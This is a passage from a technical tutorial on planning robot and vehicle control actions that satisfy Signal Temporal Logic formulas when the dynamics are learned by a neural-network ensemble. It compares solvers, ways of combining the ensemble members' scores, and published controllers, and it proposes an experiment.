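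The bound applies to networks trained from the same log, not to the real cart. If none of the forty runs went past 4.5 metres, all 59 networks may wrongly predict that the track is level beyond that point. Training another 1,000 networks from that log could raise the bound to 99.7%, but the cart would still overrun on the slope. A bound for the real cart requires runs of the cart itself. The same formula applies to those runs, so 59 successes in 59 runs would support a 95% bound, provided that the team fixed the controller beforehand and the runs represent the conditions in which it will operate.

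## Solving for the actions and replanning

The planner uses a rule to combine the ensemble members' scores and searches for the action sequence with the highest combined score. The controller repeats this search at every step, starting from the state it has just observed.

### One decision

The pseudocode below shows one decision using the cross-entropy method, which samples random action sequences, keeps the best few and samples the next round near them. The pseudocode uses the worst-member score, but any of the other rules could replace it.

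```
given: the states observed so far, the formula, members f_1 ... f_M
mean  <- previous plan, shifted by one step
width <- starting width
repeat for each round:
    draw N action sequences around mean, with spread width
    for each sequence u:
        for each member m:
            roll out f_m under u from the latest observed state
            r_m <- robustness of observed states + rollout
        R(u) <- lowest of r_1 ... r_M
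    mean, width <- average and spread of the sequences with the highest R
apply the first action of the best sequence found in any round
observe the new state and start again
```

The program applies the best action sequence it has scored rather than the final mean. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, their mean may run into the obstacle.

With 5 members, 500 sequences, 50 steps and 5 rounds, one decision takes 5 × 500 × 50 × 5 = 625,000 model evaluations. Sampling the noise four times per member would raise this to 2.5 million. A graphics processor can run the 2,500 rollouts of a round in parallel, but each step depends on the previous state, so the 250 steps across the five rounds have to run one after another. A controller that acts ten times a second has 0.4 milliseconds for each step.

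Dropping poor action sequences before all ensemble members have scored them saves the most time when a processor runs the rollouts one at a time. It saves little in a parallel batch, because the remaining rollouts take about as long as the full batch.

### Mixed-integer programs

If every member is linear, a solver can find the best sequence exactly by treating the problem as a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem, here with linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1. To maximise worst-member robustness, the planner maximises a variable r subject to r ≤ r_m(u) for every member m. The minimums inside the formula work the same way. A maximum over a₁, …, a_n needs binary variables z₁, …, z_n:

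r ≤ a_i + L(1 − z_i) for every i, and z₁ + … + z_n = 1,

where L is a large constant. One z_i equals 1, which limits r to that a_i, and L makes the other constraints irrelevant. The solver picks the i that allows the largest r.

At ten steps a second, "eventually" requires 40 binary variables for each member of the cart's ensemble. Five members require 200, because each may predict that the cart reaches the 4-metre mark at a different time.

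A mixed-integer solver that runs to completion either finds the best plan or proves that no plan satisfies the formula. Gradient and sampling methods offer neither guarantee. But a mixed-integer solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. Some neural networks can also be encoded in a mixed-integer program. A ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, needs at most one binary variable per step. Five networks with 200 such units each would therefore need up to 50,000 binary variables over 50 steps.

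In Farahani, Raman and Murray (2015), *Robust Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis*, the planner has to allow for the worst disturbance in a bounded set. The test system was a simulated spring and damper that had to move from 4.2 metres into the range from 5 to 6 metres within three seconds. All the methods achieved this, but their computation times differed widely:

| Method | Treatment of the disturbance | Time (s) |
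|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No uncertainty | 23.8 |
| Counterexamples | Adds one harmful disturbance at a time | 127.5 |
| Dual | Turns the search for the worst disturbance into a minimisation | 133.3 |
| Monte Carlo | Requires the plan to work under every sampled disturbance | 5,627 |
| Parametric | Computes the worst disturbance as a function of the actions | 14,648 |

The Monte Carlo version is the closest to planning with an ensemble. Replacing its sampled disturbances with linear members gives the worst-member problem.

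The much faster counterexample method of Farahani, Raman and Murray can also be adapted to ensembles, though they did not test it on one. The planner finds the best plan for one member and then scores it under the others, which takes only simulation. If the score is no lower under any of them, the plan is optimal for the whole ensemble, because adding members can never raise the best achievable worst-case score. Otherwise, the planner adds the member under which the plan scored lowest and solves again. Farahani, Raman and Murray warn that this loop may never end when there are infinitely many disturbances, but with five members it ends after at most five rounds.

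### Gradients through smooth robustness

Gradient methods start from a guess and repeatedly adjust all the actions in the direction that raises the score fastest. They suit ensemble members that are neural networks, because standard software can differentiate through them. But they usually find only a local optimum. If the initial guess passes to the left of an obstacle, the final plan tends to as well, so the planner should try several starting guesses.

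Exact robustness is hard to optimize with these methods because its minimums and maximums create kinks. Suppose the cart's peak position is proportional to the strength of the push, g, with g = 1 for plan A in the earlier example. The worst-member score is then min(4.9g − 4, 6 − 6.3g), which peaks at 0.375 when g = 0.89, slightly better than plan B's 0.3. The slope changes from 4.9 to −6.3 at this peak, so a method with fixed steps jumps back and forth across it.

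A common remedy is the log-sum-exp minimum:

smin(a₁, …, a_n) = −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−ka_n)).

The sum inside the logarithm lies between its largest term and n times that term, so the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and at most ln(n)/k below it. The error is largest when all the terms are equal. At k = 10, it can reach 0.37 for 40 terms. Five ensemble members increase the number of terms to 200 and the maximum error to 0.53, more than half of the cart's best possible score of 1. Limiting the error to 0.05 with 200 terms would require k = 106, but a larger k makes the kinks sharper again.

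The bias can change the ranking of plans, because it depends on how many terms are near the minimum. Suppose one plan has a margin of 0.5 at all 40 steps, and another has a margin of 0.2 at one step and 1 at the others. At k = 10, their smooth scores are 0.13 and 0.20, so the planner would choose the second plan, even though its exact margin is smaller.

A smooth score is sound if a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula. The log-sum-exp minimum is safe because it underestimates the true minimum, but the corresponding maximum, (1/k) ln(Σ e^(ka_i)), overestimates the true maximum. If the cart stalls at 3.8 metres for 20 steps, its margin for reaching 4 metres is −0.2 at every step. With k = 10, the smooth maximum is +0.1, even though the cart never reaches 4 metres.

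To fix this, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, replace the smooth maximum with a weighted average,

Σ a_i e^(ka_i) / Σ e^(ka_i),

which can never exceed the largest term. For the stalled cart it gives −0.2. Using the log-sum-exp minimum across members as well keeps the score sound, so a positive value means that the plan satisfies the formula under every member. The score can still be negative for a plan that satisfies the formula, but this error vanishes as k grows.

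In a test with random starting positions and k = 1, plans from this score had an average exact robustness of 0.174, compared with −0.120 for the log-sum-exp version. A small k also made the robot spend extra time inside its target regions. For a route through a narrow tunnel, Gilpin and colleagues raised k to 10 because a more conservative score would have kept them from finding the solution.

### Masked gradients

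When k is large, nearly all of the gradient comes from one margin, at one time, under one ensemble member. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) calls dependence on a single time "locality" and dependence on a single part of the formula "masking". The cart's two requirements give 80 margins per member over 40 steps, or 400 for five members. An update that improves only the lowest margin may lower another member's score. With "or", the optimiser keeps improving whichever option looks best at the start, even if that option can never succeed.

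Uzun and colleagues replace the minimum with a function that uses all the margins. In its simplest form, and without a small constant that keeps it smooth, it equals

- the geometric mean (a₁a₂…a_n)^(1/n) if all the margins are positive
- −√((1/n) Σ min(a_i, 0)²) otherwise.

The result always has the same sign as the true minimum. If a planner combined the five members' scores in this way, it would give plan A −0.13 and plan B 0.46, and so would still reject A. But the result can differ in size from the true minimum. Margins of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.3, which overstates how much model error the plan can tolerate. A planner that optimises this function should therefore compute the exact robustness of the final plan.

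The table follows the comparison in Uzun and colleagues. It includes the arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues, introduced earlier.

| Score | Smooth | Positive only if satisfied | Positive whenever satisfied | Avoids locality and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-sum-exp | Yes | Only as k grows | Only as k grows | No |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only as k grows | No |
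| Arithmetic-geometric mean | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these scores evaluate the formula only at the sampled times. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) extends the generalised mean to continuous time by replacing its sums and products with integrals, which it computes as extra state variables. Its examples include a simulated quadrotor with a known model. Applying the method to an ensemble would require members that predict rates of change, because a network that predicts only the next sampled state does not predict the motion between samples.

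### Sampling

Sampling methods need only the scores of candidate action sequences, so they work with exact robustness and any kind of ensemble member. The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) use the scores only to rank the candidates. CMA-ES also learns which actions should change together, such as pushing harder now and braking harder later.

Path integral control uses the size of the scores as well. It adds random perturbations to the current plan, then moves the plan by their weighted average. Each perturbation's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), where the temperature λ controls how strongly the best perturbations dominate the average. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) reduces both λ and the size of the perturbations each round,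 so the search starts broad and settles on one plan.

They compared this solver with four others on problems with a single known model. In the easier problem below, a vehicle had to reach a box and avoid one obstacle. In the harder one, a car had to avoid five obstacles and spend two consecutive steps in each of three areas.

| Solver | 15 steps, one obstacle | 50 steps, five obstacles |
|---|---|---|
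| Mixed-integer | 1.16 s | Not within 3,600 s |
| Gradient, exact robustness | 1.27 s | Not within 3,600 s |
| Gradient, smooth robustness | 0.34 s | Not within 3,600 s |
| CMA-ES | 1.62 s | 79.8 s |
| Path integral | 0.12 s | 25.1 s |

All five solvers satisfied the easier formula at similar cost. On another small problem, the mixed-integer solver was the fastest, while the gradient method with exact robustness returned a plan that violated the formula.

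To solve the harder problem, the path integral solver ran 40 rounds of 81,650 sequences of 50 steps each, or 163 million model evaluations. This was manageable because the car model was a few lines of trigonometry. The same search with an ensemble of five neural networks would need 817 million evaluations, about 1,300 times as many as the decision described above. Halder and colleagues also tuned each solver's settings for these problems, which a controller facing a new situation cannot do.

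Mixed-integer programming is the best choice when the members are linear and the formula is short, especially if the engineer needs proof that no plan exists. Gradient methods suit smooth members with many actions per step, if a rough plan is available to start from. Sampling is the default for a few neural members with a handful of actions per step, since it needs no smoothing and runs well on a graphics processor. A planner can also use sampling to find a rough plan and then improve it with gradients. None of the comparisons above used a neural ensemble, so this advice is partly a judgement about how the results carry over.

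### Ensemble path integral control

Abraham, Handa and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control*, adapted path integral control to an ensemble. Their members are physics simulators with different values for unknown quantities, such as an object's mass or the position of a door's hinge. The planner rolls out K perturbed sequences in each of N simulators. Rollout k in simulator n has cost S and receives a weight proportional to

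p_n e^(−S/λ),

where p_n is the current probability of that simulator. The planner divides all the weights by their total over every simulator and rollout, then adds the weighted perturbations to the plan. After each real step, it raises the probability of the simulators that predicted the step well.

Pooling the weights this way can favor risky perturbations. Suppose there are two equally probable members, the temperature is 1 and the score is the negative of the cost. A bold perturbation scores +1 under one member and −1 under the other, while a cautious one scores 0 under both. If each perturbation were simulated under both members, the bold one would have a total weight of e + 1/e ≈ 3.09 and the cautious one would have 2, even though their average scores are equal.

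The published algorithm differs slightly because it draws a new perturbation for every rollout. Each perturbation therefore runs in only one simulator and gets one weight, which is 2.72 or 0.37 for a bold perturbation and 1 for a cautious one. Over many rollouts, similar perturbations are equally likely to run in either simulator, so bold perturbations have an average weight of 1.54, compared with 1 for cautious ones. This is the same ratio as before, so the algorithm favours risk on average. A single update also depends on which perturbations ran in which simulators. The experiments used 10 to 40 simulators with only one to four perturbations in each, so chance may affect each update a lot.

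The effect is larger at lower temperatures. At λ = 10, the bold perturbation would have a total weight of 2.01 against 2, but at λ = 0.1 it would have about 22,000. Pooling also gives more weight to optimistic members. If one member's scores were all 2 points higher than another's, its perturbations would get 7.4 times the weight at λ = 1.

A planner can avoid both problems by running each perturbation under every member and combining the scores before computing the weight:

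| Weighting at λ = 1 | Scores +1 and −1 | Scores 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the members' weights | 3.09 | 2 |
| Average the scores, then weight | 1 | 1 |
| Take the worst score, then weight | 0.37 | 1 |

The disadvantage is that, for the same number of rollouts, a planner with five members can try only a fifth as many perturbations.

In practice, Abraham and colleagues' controller appeared cautious. A real robot arm pushing a block of unknown mass and friction began with light taps. This may be because the planner averages perturbations that work best in different simulators, so they partly cancel. Learning during the task also helped. In a simulated test, a robot hand with unknown finger strengths turned a die about as successfully as a controller given the true values, and its estimates settled within about four seconds.

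Reweighting helps less where the ensemble has no data. A member that predicts the cart well on the level track may gain nearly all the probability before the cart reaches the slope, where that member could be the worst of the five.

### Keeping track of the past

When a controller replans partway through a run, some of the states that the formula refers to are already in the past. The planner must therefore score the observed states, which are the same for every ensemble member, followed by the predicted ones. If it restarted "reach 4 metres within four seconds" at every step, the deadline would keep moving and the cart might never arrive.

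Some requirements apply repeatedly, such as "at every moment, the cart must reach the charging point within the next four seconds". For these, Sadraddini and Belta's controller keeps a history as long as the formula's horizon. At each step, it enforces the formula for every starting time whose window is still open and for a chosen number of future starting times. If it can do this at every step, the actual run satisfies the formula throughout. Planning for more future starting times can reveal problems earlier, but in an uncertain system it also makes the worst-case predictions more pessimistic, sometimes so much that no plan is feasible.

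For a requirement with a fixed end time, the horizon shrinks as the run proceeds. Over a 50-step run, the planner described above would need about 16 million model evaluations, compared with 31 million if it always planned 50 steps ahead, but the early plans would still take a lot of computation.

*Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids these long rollouts by turning the formula into a schedule. For the cart, a simple schedule would require it to be past 1 metre after one second, past 2 metres after two seconds and so on. A planner with a short horizon can then check whether the cart is behind schedule. The paper's version uses a control barrier function, a function of state and time that must stay nonnegative, and corrects planned actions that would make it negative.

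The tests covered four simulated rover missions of ten seconds each, at 100 steps a second. Across the versions with limited actuation, the new controller needed 5 to 18 seconds of computation per mission and succeeded in every completed trial. The reported success rate excludes one of its 20 trials on the first mission, which ended without a feasible action. Path integral control with a robustness objective needed 91 to 1,061 seconds, and its success rate fell to 55% on the mission with 13 obstacles.

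The schedule has to be designed for each formula, and the method covers only part of STL. It also assumes known dynamics, and Zhao and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics to future work. An ensemble planner could require every member's predicted next state to stay on schedule, which would rely on one-step predictions instead of long rollouts.

### Robustness-to-go

Past states can also make the robustness score useless for choosing between plans. Suppose a gust pushes a vehicle to within 0.1 metres of the edge of its corridor. From then on, no plan can score above 0.1, so a plan that returns to the centre gets the same score as one that stays 0.1 metres from the edge.

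*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller et al., 2026) uses robustness-to-go to keep small past margins from limiting the score. It replaces the margin of each past predicate with +∞ if the predicate was true and −∞ if it was false, and leaves future margins unchanged. Past events still determine what remains to be done, and the sign of the score still correctly indicates whether the whole trajectory satisfies the formula.

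The controller can compute this score without storing past states by rewriting the formula after each observation, a method called formula progression. If the cart has not reached the 4-metre mark in the observations at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, the requirement from the next step onwards is F[0,1](x ≥ 4) ∧ G[0,1](x ≤ 6). Once the cart has reached the mark, the "eventually" part disappears. The rewritten formula is the same for all members of an ensemble.

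Ilyes and colleagues tested robustness-to-go in a replanning controller that used CMA-ES, with 50 simulated runs per method. It raised the success rate from 80% to 96% in a task where the robot had to stay inside a region that moved unpredictably. In a second task, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and a moving person, the rate rose from 68% to 74%, but this is a difference of only three runs and could easily be chance.

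The new score does not reward the robot for staying at a goal or moving further into it, because "eventually" is satisfied when the robot first enters. Ilyes and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, since no later disturbance can undo a past success. This reasoning depends on accurate observations. If a sensor is off by 5 centimetres, a robot that appears to be 1 centimetre inside the goal may never have reached it, so the engineer should shrink the goal by the possible measurement error.

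### One action sequence or a plan that reacts

The planner described so far looks for a single action sequence that works under every member, although the controller will observe the state and replan after each action. This can make a feasible task look impossible. In the earlier example, a steady push moves the cart at 0.9 metres per second under a slow member and 1.6 under a fast one. If distance is proportional to the total push, no sequence can bring the cart to 4 metres under the slow member and keep it within 6 under the fast one, and the best worst-member score is −0.4.

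Replanning solves the problem even if the controller never works out which member is right. At each step, it computes the best single sequence for both members from the observed position and applies the first push. The table shows the worst-member score of each new plan:

| Time of plan (s) | Real cart is slow | Real cart is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
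| 3 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The slow cart finishes at 4.44 metres and the fast one at 5.20, so both satisfy the formula. A controller that moved only when it had a positive score would have failed.

The planner can take future observations into account by requiring all members to share only the first action, after which each has its own sequence. In this example, the cart could push for one second, measure how far it had moved and then aim for 5 metres, scoring 1 under either member as long as the motor is strong enough. With five members, the search has almost five times as many variables. Planning this way also relies on one observation to reveal which member is right. That is too optimistic when sensors are noisy or the members differ only further along the track, so a planner can share more of the early actions.

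The planner can also plan a feedback rule together with the actions, as in the tube method of Ma and colleagues. The rule corrects deviations during the rollout, so the ensemble members' trajectories spread less and the worst score is less pessimistic.

### When no plan is left

A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees one at the next. Proofs of this property usually show that the remainder of the old plan, with a safe action added at the end, is still a valid plan. They assume that the planner allowed for the next state. An ensemble cannot guarantee this, because the real system may reach a state that no member predicted. Sadraddini and Belta do not prove that a solution always exists, even with known dynamics and bounded disturbances.

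They deal with infeasibility by adding slack variables to the predicates. For example, the impossible requirement −2 ≥ 0 becomes −2 + ζ ≥ 0, which holds once ζ is at least 2. The controller minimises the slack, so it violates the formula as little as possible. Maximising robustness has a similar effect and needs no extra variables.

After a violation that later actions cannot repair, the score is little help in choosing what to do next. If the cart has already reached 6.2 metres, its exact robustness can never again exceed −0.2, so stopping there scores no worse than returning to 5 metres. Robustness-to-go is −∞ for every plan, so even stopping and continuing forward score the same. The simulations of Ilyes and colleagues avoid this problem because they end at the first violation, but the controller of a real machine must still choose an action. The engineer should specify a recovery requirement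 in advance, such as returning within the limit as soon as possible and staying there, and switch the planner to it when the original formula can no longer hold.

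## Controllers that have been built and what they achieved

The closest published controllers each contain some of the parts described so far. One maximises STL robustness under a single learned network, and another averages robustness over many sampled models. Several others sound similar but learn something other than the dynamics.

### One learned network

Kapoor and colleagues built the simplest version in 2020. They trained one deterministic network on simulator trajectories generated with random actions. At every step, CMA-ES searched for the action sequence with the highest predicted robustness. The table shows their results on five simulated tasks, averaged over 30 runs each. The last column follows from the formulas.

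| Task | Requirement | Training trajectories | Horizon (steps) | Robustness | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Always keep the cart within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° | 2,000 | 10 | 0.069 ± 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Mountain car | Eventually pass position 0.4 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.047 ± 0.001 | – |
| Robot arm | Eventually come within 0.1 of the goal on each axis | 2,000 | 10 | 0.067 ± 0.006 | 0.1 |
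| Cruise control | Eventually keep the gap between 15 and 50 | 400 | 2 | 7.679 ± 5.47 | 17.5 |
| Parking | Eventually come within 0.02 of the spot on both axes | 400 | 5 | 0.0169 ± 0.0038 | 0.02 |

Every average is positive, and the arm reached its goal on every run. The controller also scored well on the simulators' usual rewards, although it never used them. It received the full 200 points for balancing the pole and 89 for the mountain car, just short of the 90 needed to solve that task.

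The cruise-control result is weaker than it looks because its formula, FG(50 > d > 15), only requires the gap d to stay in range from some moment onwards. In a finite recording, the last moment alone can satisfy this, so the score depends only on how far d is inside or outside the range at the end. A car that came dangerously close to the car ahead and then dropped back into range would still get a positive score. To require a safe gap throughout, the formula would have to be G(50 > d > 15).

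Kapoor and colleagues did not test an ensemble, so their results do not show whether one would have done better. Their experiments favoured a single model because simulated data were plentiful, random actions explored the relevant states well, and four of the five planning horizons were ten steps or fewer.

A single model does not indicate where its training data run out. Searching for the highest score also tends to select plans whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 pushes would all score the same on the real cart, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest predicted score would then exceed the true score by 0.97 on average. Averaging the scores of five ensemble members with independent errors would reduce this to 0.43. In practice, the excess is smaller because similar pushes have similar errors,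 and averaging reduces it less because members trained on the same log share some errors.

### Averaging over sampled models

Liu and colleagues (2021) averaged over models, as described earlier, but trained a recurrent network in advance to choose the actions, so their controller does not search for them while it runs. The network needs memory because the right action can depend on the past, such as which of two regions the robot has already visited.

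The learned dynamics model in this work is not deterministic, though Manganaris and colleagues describe it that way. Its two networks use a random dropout mask in each training rollout. The real system is assumed to be deterministic.

In the main test, the policy directly controlled the joint torques of a simulated seven-joint robot arm. Within six seconds, the arm had to hold its gripper in a "pick" region for half a second and later in a "place" region for another half second. It also had to keep the gripper nearly vertical and avoid hitting an obstacle, the table or the robot's own body.

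Training went in cycles. Liu and colleagues first ran the arm 100 times with random torques, fitted the model and trained the policy on it. In each of the next four cycles, they ran the current policy 20 times, added the data and retrained both networks and policy, which makes 180 runs in total. After every cycle, they tested the policy from 100 random starting states, with and without a safety filter:

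| Cycle | Success with filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Unsafe without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 83% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The filter uses control barrier functions to change the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the predicted next state far enough from each safety limit. The required distance allows for three standard deviations of error, so it grows with the model's uncertainty, which the filter estimates from predictions under 20 dropout masks. The filter prevented more than half of the violations in the first cycle and all of them in the second. It also lowered the success rate in cycles 2 to 4, probably because the policy had trained without it.

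Averaging cannot explain the rise from 0% to 100%, because the policy trained on 200 sampled models in every cycle, including the first, when it never succeeded. The data changed between cycles, since random torques rarely produce anything like picking and placing, whereas each new policy took the arm closer to the states that the task requires. The policy also had more training by the end. The study did not test a policy trained on one fixed model, so its results do not show how much averaging helped. Such a policy might have reached 100% from the same 180 runs, or it might have learned to exploit that model's errors and stalled.

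Liu and colleagues also tested the method on three real ground robots. Two acted as ambulances, which had to reach a fire within 8 seconds and be back at the hospital between 8 and 15 seconds. The third acted as a fire engine, which had to visit a hydrant and then stay at the fire from 10 to 15 seconds. All three had to keep their distance from one another and stay within bounds. After four cycles, the policy succeeded in all 20 tests.

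Training used 2,372 transitions, or about 13 minutes of driving. Under the paper's settings, the four cycles included 110 runs of at least 45 steps each, which would have given at least 4,950 transitions if completed. The average run therefore lasted less than half its planned length, presumably because the robots stopped whenever they crossed a safety limit.

By the binomial bound given earlier, 20 successes in 20 tests support a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence, so the policy could still fail in one run out of seven. The 100 successes on the simulated arm support a rate of at least 97%. Twenty tests are also too few for comparing methods. Even if a single-model policy had succeeded in only 17 of 20, the difference could be due to chance, because two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time.

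### Controllers that do not learn the dynamics

In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023), Meng and Fan also train a neural network to choose actions that maximise robustness, but the equations of motion are given and training computes gradients through them. At run time, the network proposes a sequence of 10 to 25 actions and the controller applies the first. If the predicted trajectory violates the formula, a backup policy tries a grid of alternative first actions, lets the network complete each sequence and picks the one with the highest robustness. If none satisfies the formula, the backup policy tries longer sequences of alternatives and looks for a plan that at least satisfies the safety requirements.

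They compared this controller with nine others on six simulated tasks. They measured STL accuracy, the share of time steps from which the next short stretch of the run satisfies the formula. Even without the backup policy, their network beat most of the others by 20 percentage points on a ship-tracking task, 45 on robot navigation and 8 on a robot arm. It was about 3 points behind the best controller on the other three tasks. A cross-entropy planner that maximised STL robustness did slightly better than the network alone on three tasks, but the network with the backup policy consistently beat the planner.

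Two of the weaker methods, PETS (from Chua and colleagues) and model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), used ensembles of learned dynamics models. Their results are weak evidence about planning for STL with an ensemble, because PETS maximised a hand-crafted reward and MBPO was rewarded for STL accuracy, which does not measure the margin. Both also had to learn dynamics that were already built into the winning controller.

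Meng and Fan suggest that the learning was hard because the state included extra variables, such as the remaining battery time, which jumps back to its full value at a charging station. An engineer who builds an ensemble can avoid some of this difficulty by computing the timers exactly from their known rules and using the networks only to predict the physical motion.

In another test, the researchers moved one of the ship's obstacles and enlarged another, creating situations unlike those in training. The backup policy raised the share of safe runs from 6% to 100% and STL accuracy from 54% to 85%. It could still predict each trajectory correctly because the ship's dynamics had not changed. If it had to rely on a faulty learned model, it would check its plans using the same wrong predictions as the controller.

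In their traffic task, training for a margin also improved accuracy in new scenarios. The network reached 78.8% when training rewarded robustness only up to zero, and 95.7% when it rewarded robustness up to 0.5.

*Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) uses known, deterministic dynamics, although its title can suggest learned ones. Its "dropout" applies to the controller. At randomly chosen time steps, training uses the actions of an older version of the controller, which makes gradients easier to compute over long tasks. The objective is similar in form to worst-member robustness. It maximises the lowest score over a sample of starting states, and replacing those states with ensemble members would give the worst-member rule.

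*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cho and Oh, 2018) uses a Gaussian process to learn from expert demonstrations how much margin each traffic rule should have in each situation. A negative margin permits a violation, because a driver sometimes has to break one rule to follow another, for example by crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. The controller then plans by solving a mixed-integer program, using a known vehicle model that it linearises at every step.

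Cho and Oh show example trajectories in two driving scenarios and on recorded traffic from a Los Angeles highway. In one example, a controller that directly imitates the expert hits the obstacle, while theirs avoids it. They report no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the method is. When the Gaussian process is very uncertain, the controller sets the required margin to zero. This permits no rule violation, but it leaves no room for errors in the vehicle model. A planner with an uncertain dynamics model should require a larger margin instead.

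### Recent work on separate parts of the problem

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) is the closest recent work on planning over several models under a temporal formula. Its planner updates a probability distribution over possible models after every observation. It simulates many futures with models sampled from this distribution and searches for the action most likely to lead to satisfying the formula. Because the simulated futures include these updates, the planner can also choose an action for what it would reveal about the system. However, the formulas are in linear temporal logic, so there is no margin of satisfaction to maximise. The objective also averages over the models and does not protect against the worst one.

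Two other papers use STL with unknown dynamics. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) plans from recorded trajectories that were not collected for the task. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) learns without a dynamics model and requires every training episode to satisfy the formula, while a separate reward measures performance.

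Research on robust control has treated model uncertainty more thoroughly, but for simpler requirements than STL. The controller in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses a neural ensemble and guards against the worst-case model error. It worked in the experiments, but according to the paper, the method scales poorly to systems with many state variables and its error bounds may not match the real errors. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) draw a finite number of functions from a Gaussian process, use them to construct the set of states the system could reach, and prove how many functions this takes. For a formula that only requires the system to always stay safe, keeping every sampled model's trajectory safe is the same as requiring a positive worst-member score.

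*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) instead surrounds the predictions of one neural network with error sets estimated from data. In *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a planner for uncertain systems succeeded on all five of its benchmarks, including a tractor-trailer with dynamics given by a neural network, for which planning took 56 seconds. Because the network defined the benchmark's dynamics, the test did not measure what happens when a learned model is wrong.

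### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares planning with a single model, with an ensemble's average score and with its worst-member score on the same STL task, using the same data and solver. Much of the software for such a comparison already exists. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), an open-source library, includes a version of PETS. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) uses a planner based on PETS that gives each simulated particle a reward based on its whole trajectory. STL robustness could replace that reward, as long as each particle keeps the same ensemble member throughout.

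The experiment would train five networks on one log and freeze them. The same planner would run with three objectives in turn: the score under one network, the mean of the five scores, and the lowest of the five. The networks should be deterministic at first, so that noise does not obscure the comparison. Probabilistic networks could follow, since neither type is always better. In *MBRL-Lib*, PETS learned faster with deterministic ensembles on cart-pole but did better with probabilistic ones on the other two tasks.

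Freezing the data matters because of the problem in Liu and colleagues' work. If each controller collected its own data, one might perform better only because its objective led it to more useful states. A second experiment could let each controller collect its own data, over the same number of runs, to measure the combined effect of the objective and the data.

For a fair comparison, the experiment should also include a single network trained on the whole log if the ensemble members train on bootstrap samples, since each sample lacks about a third of the distinct transitions. The single-model planner uses only a fifth of the computation for the same number of candidate plans, so another version could give it five times as many. The extra candidates might not help, though. In the earlier example, searching 5,000 pushes instead of 1,000 would raise the average overestimate from 0.97 to 1.10.

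The amount of data should vary, for example from 10 to 2,000 cart runs. With 2,000 runs, all three objectives may do equally well, as Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest. Some logs should also leave out data from the track beyond 4.5 metres, to test whether the ensemble helps where it has no data.

The success rate alone would not explain why one objective did better, so the team should record several quantities:

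| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that satisfy the exact formula | Which objective is most reliable |
| Real robustness, including its lowest 5% | Whether a good average hides a few severe violations |
| Which requirement failed | Whether fewer overruns come at the price of more missed goals |
| Predicted minus real robustness, for plans carried out without replanning | How much each objective overrates the plans it selects |
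| Share of decisions with no positive-scoring plan | How often caution leaves the planner without an acceptable plan |
| Time per decision | Whether the controller could run on a real machine |

The team should test all three objectives with the same starting states and disturbances. It should also repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 separately collected logs, because runs planned with one ensemble share its errors, and even a thousand of them might show only that this ensemble happened to be good. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the team would need about 430 independent runs per objective for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95%, or about 73 for a difference between 80% and 95%. Runs that share a log are not fully independent, so the team would need more than this.

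## Checking whether disagreement matches model error

Every rule for combining the members' scores relies on their disagreement as evidence about model error. An engineer can test this assumption on runs of the real system that no member trained on. The test must check whether the spread is larger where the error is larger, and whether the size of the spread matches the size of the error.

Suppose the members' spread for four held-out runs of the cart is 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, and the real errors are 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. The spread puts the runs in the right order, so it could help a planner choose between plans. But an engineer who took it as an estimate of the error would leave a margin ten times too small. Some methods can tolerate a constant factor like this. For example, a planner that subtracts a multiple of the spread from a reward can use a larger multiple. But a robustness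 margin is a distance, so a spread used to set one needs the right size as well as the right order.

### Rank correlation, coverage and the error-to-spread ratio

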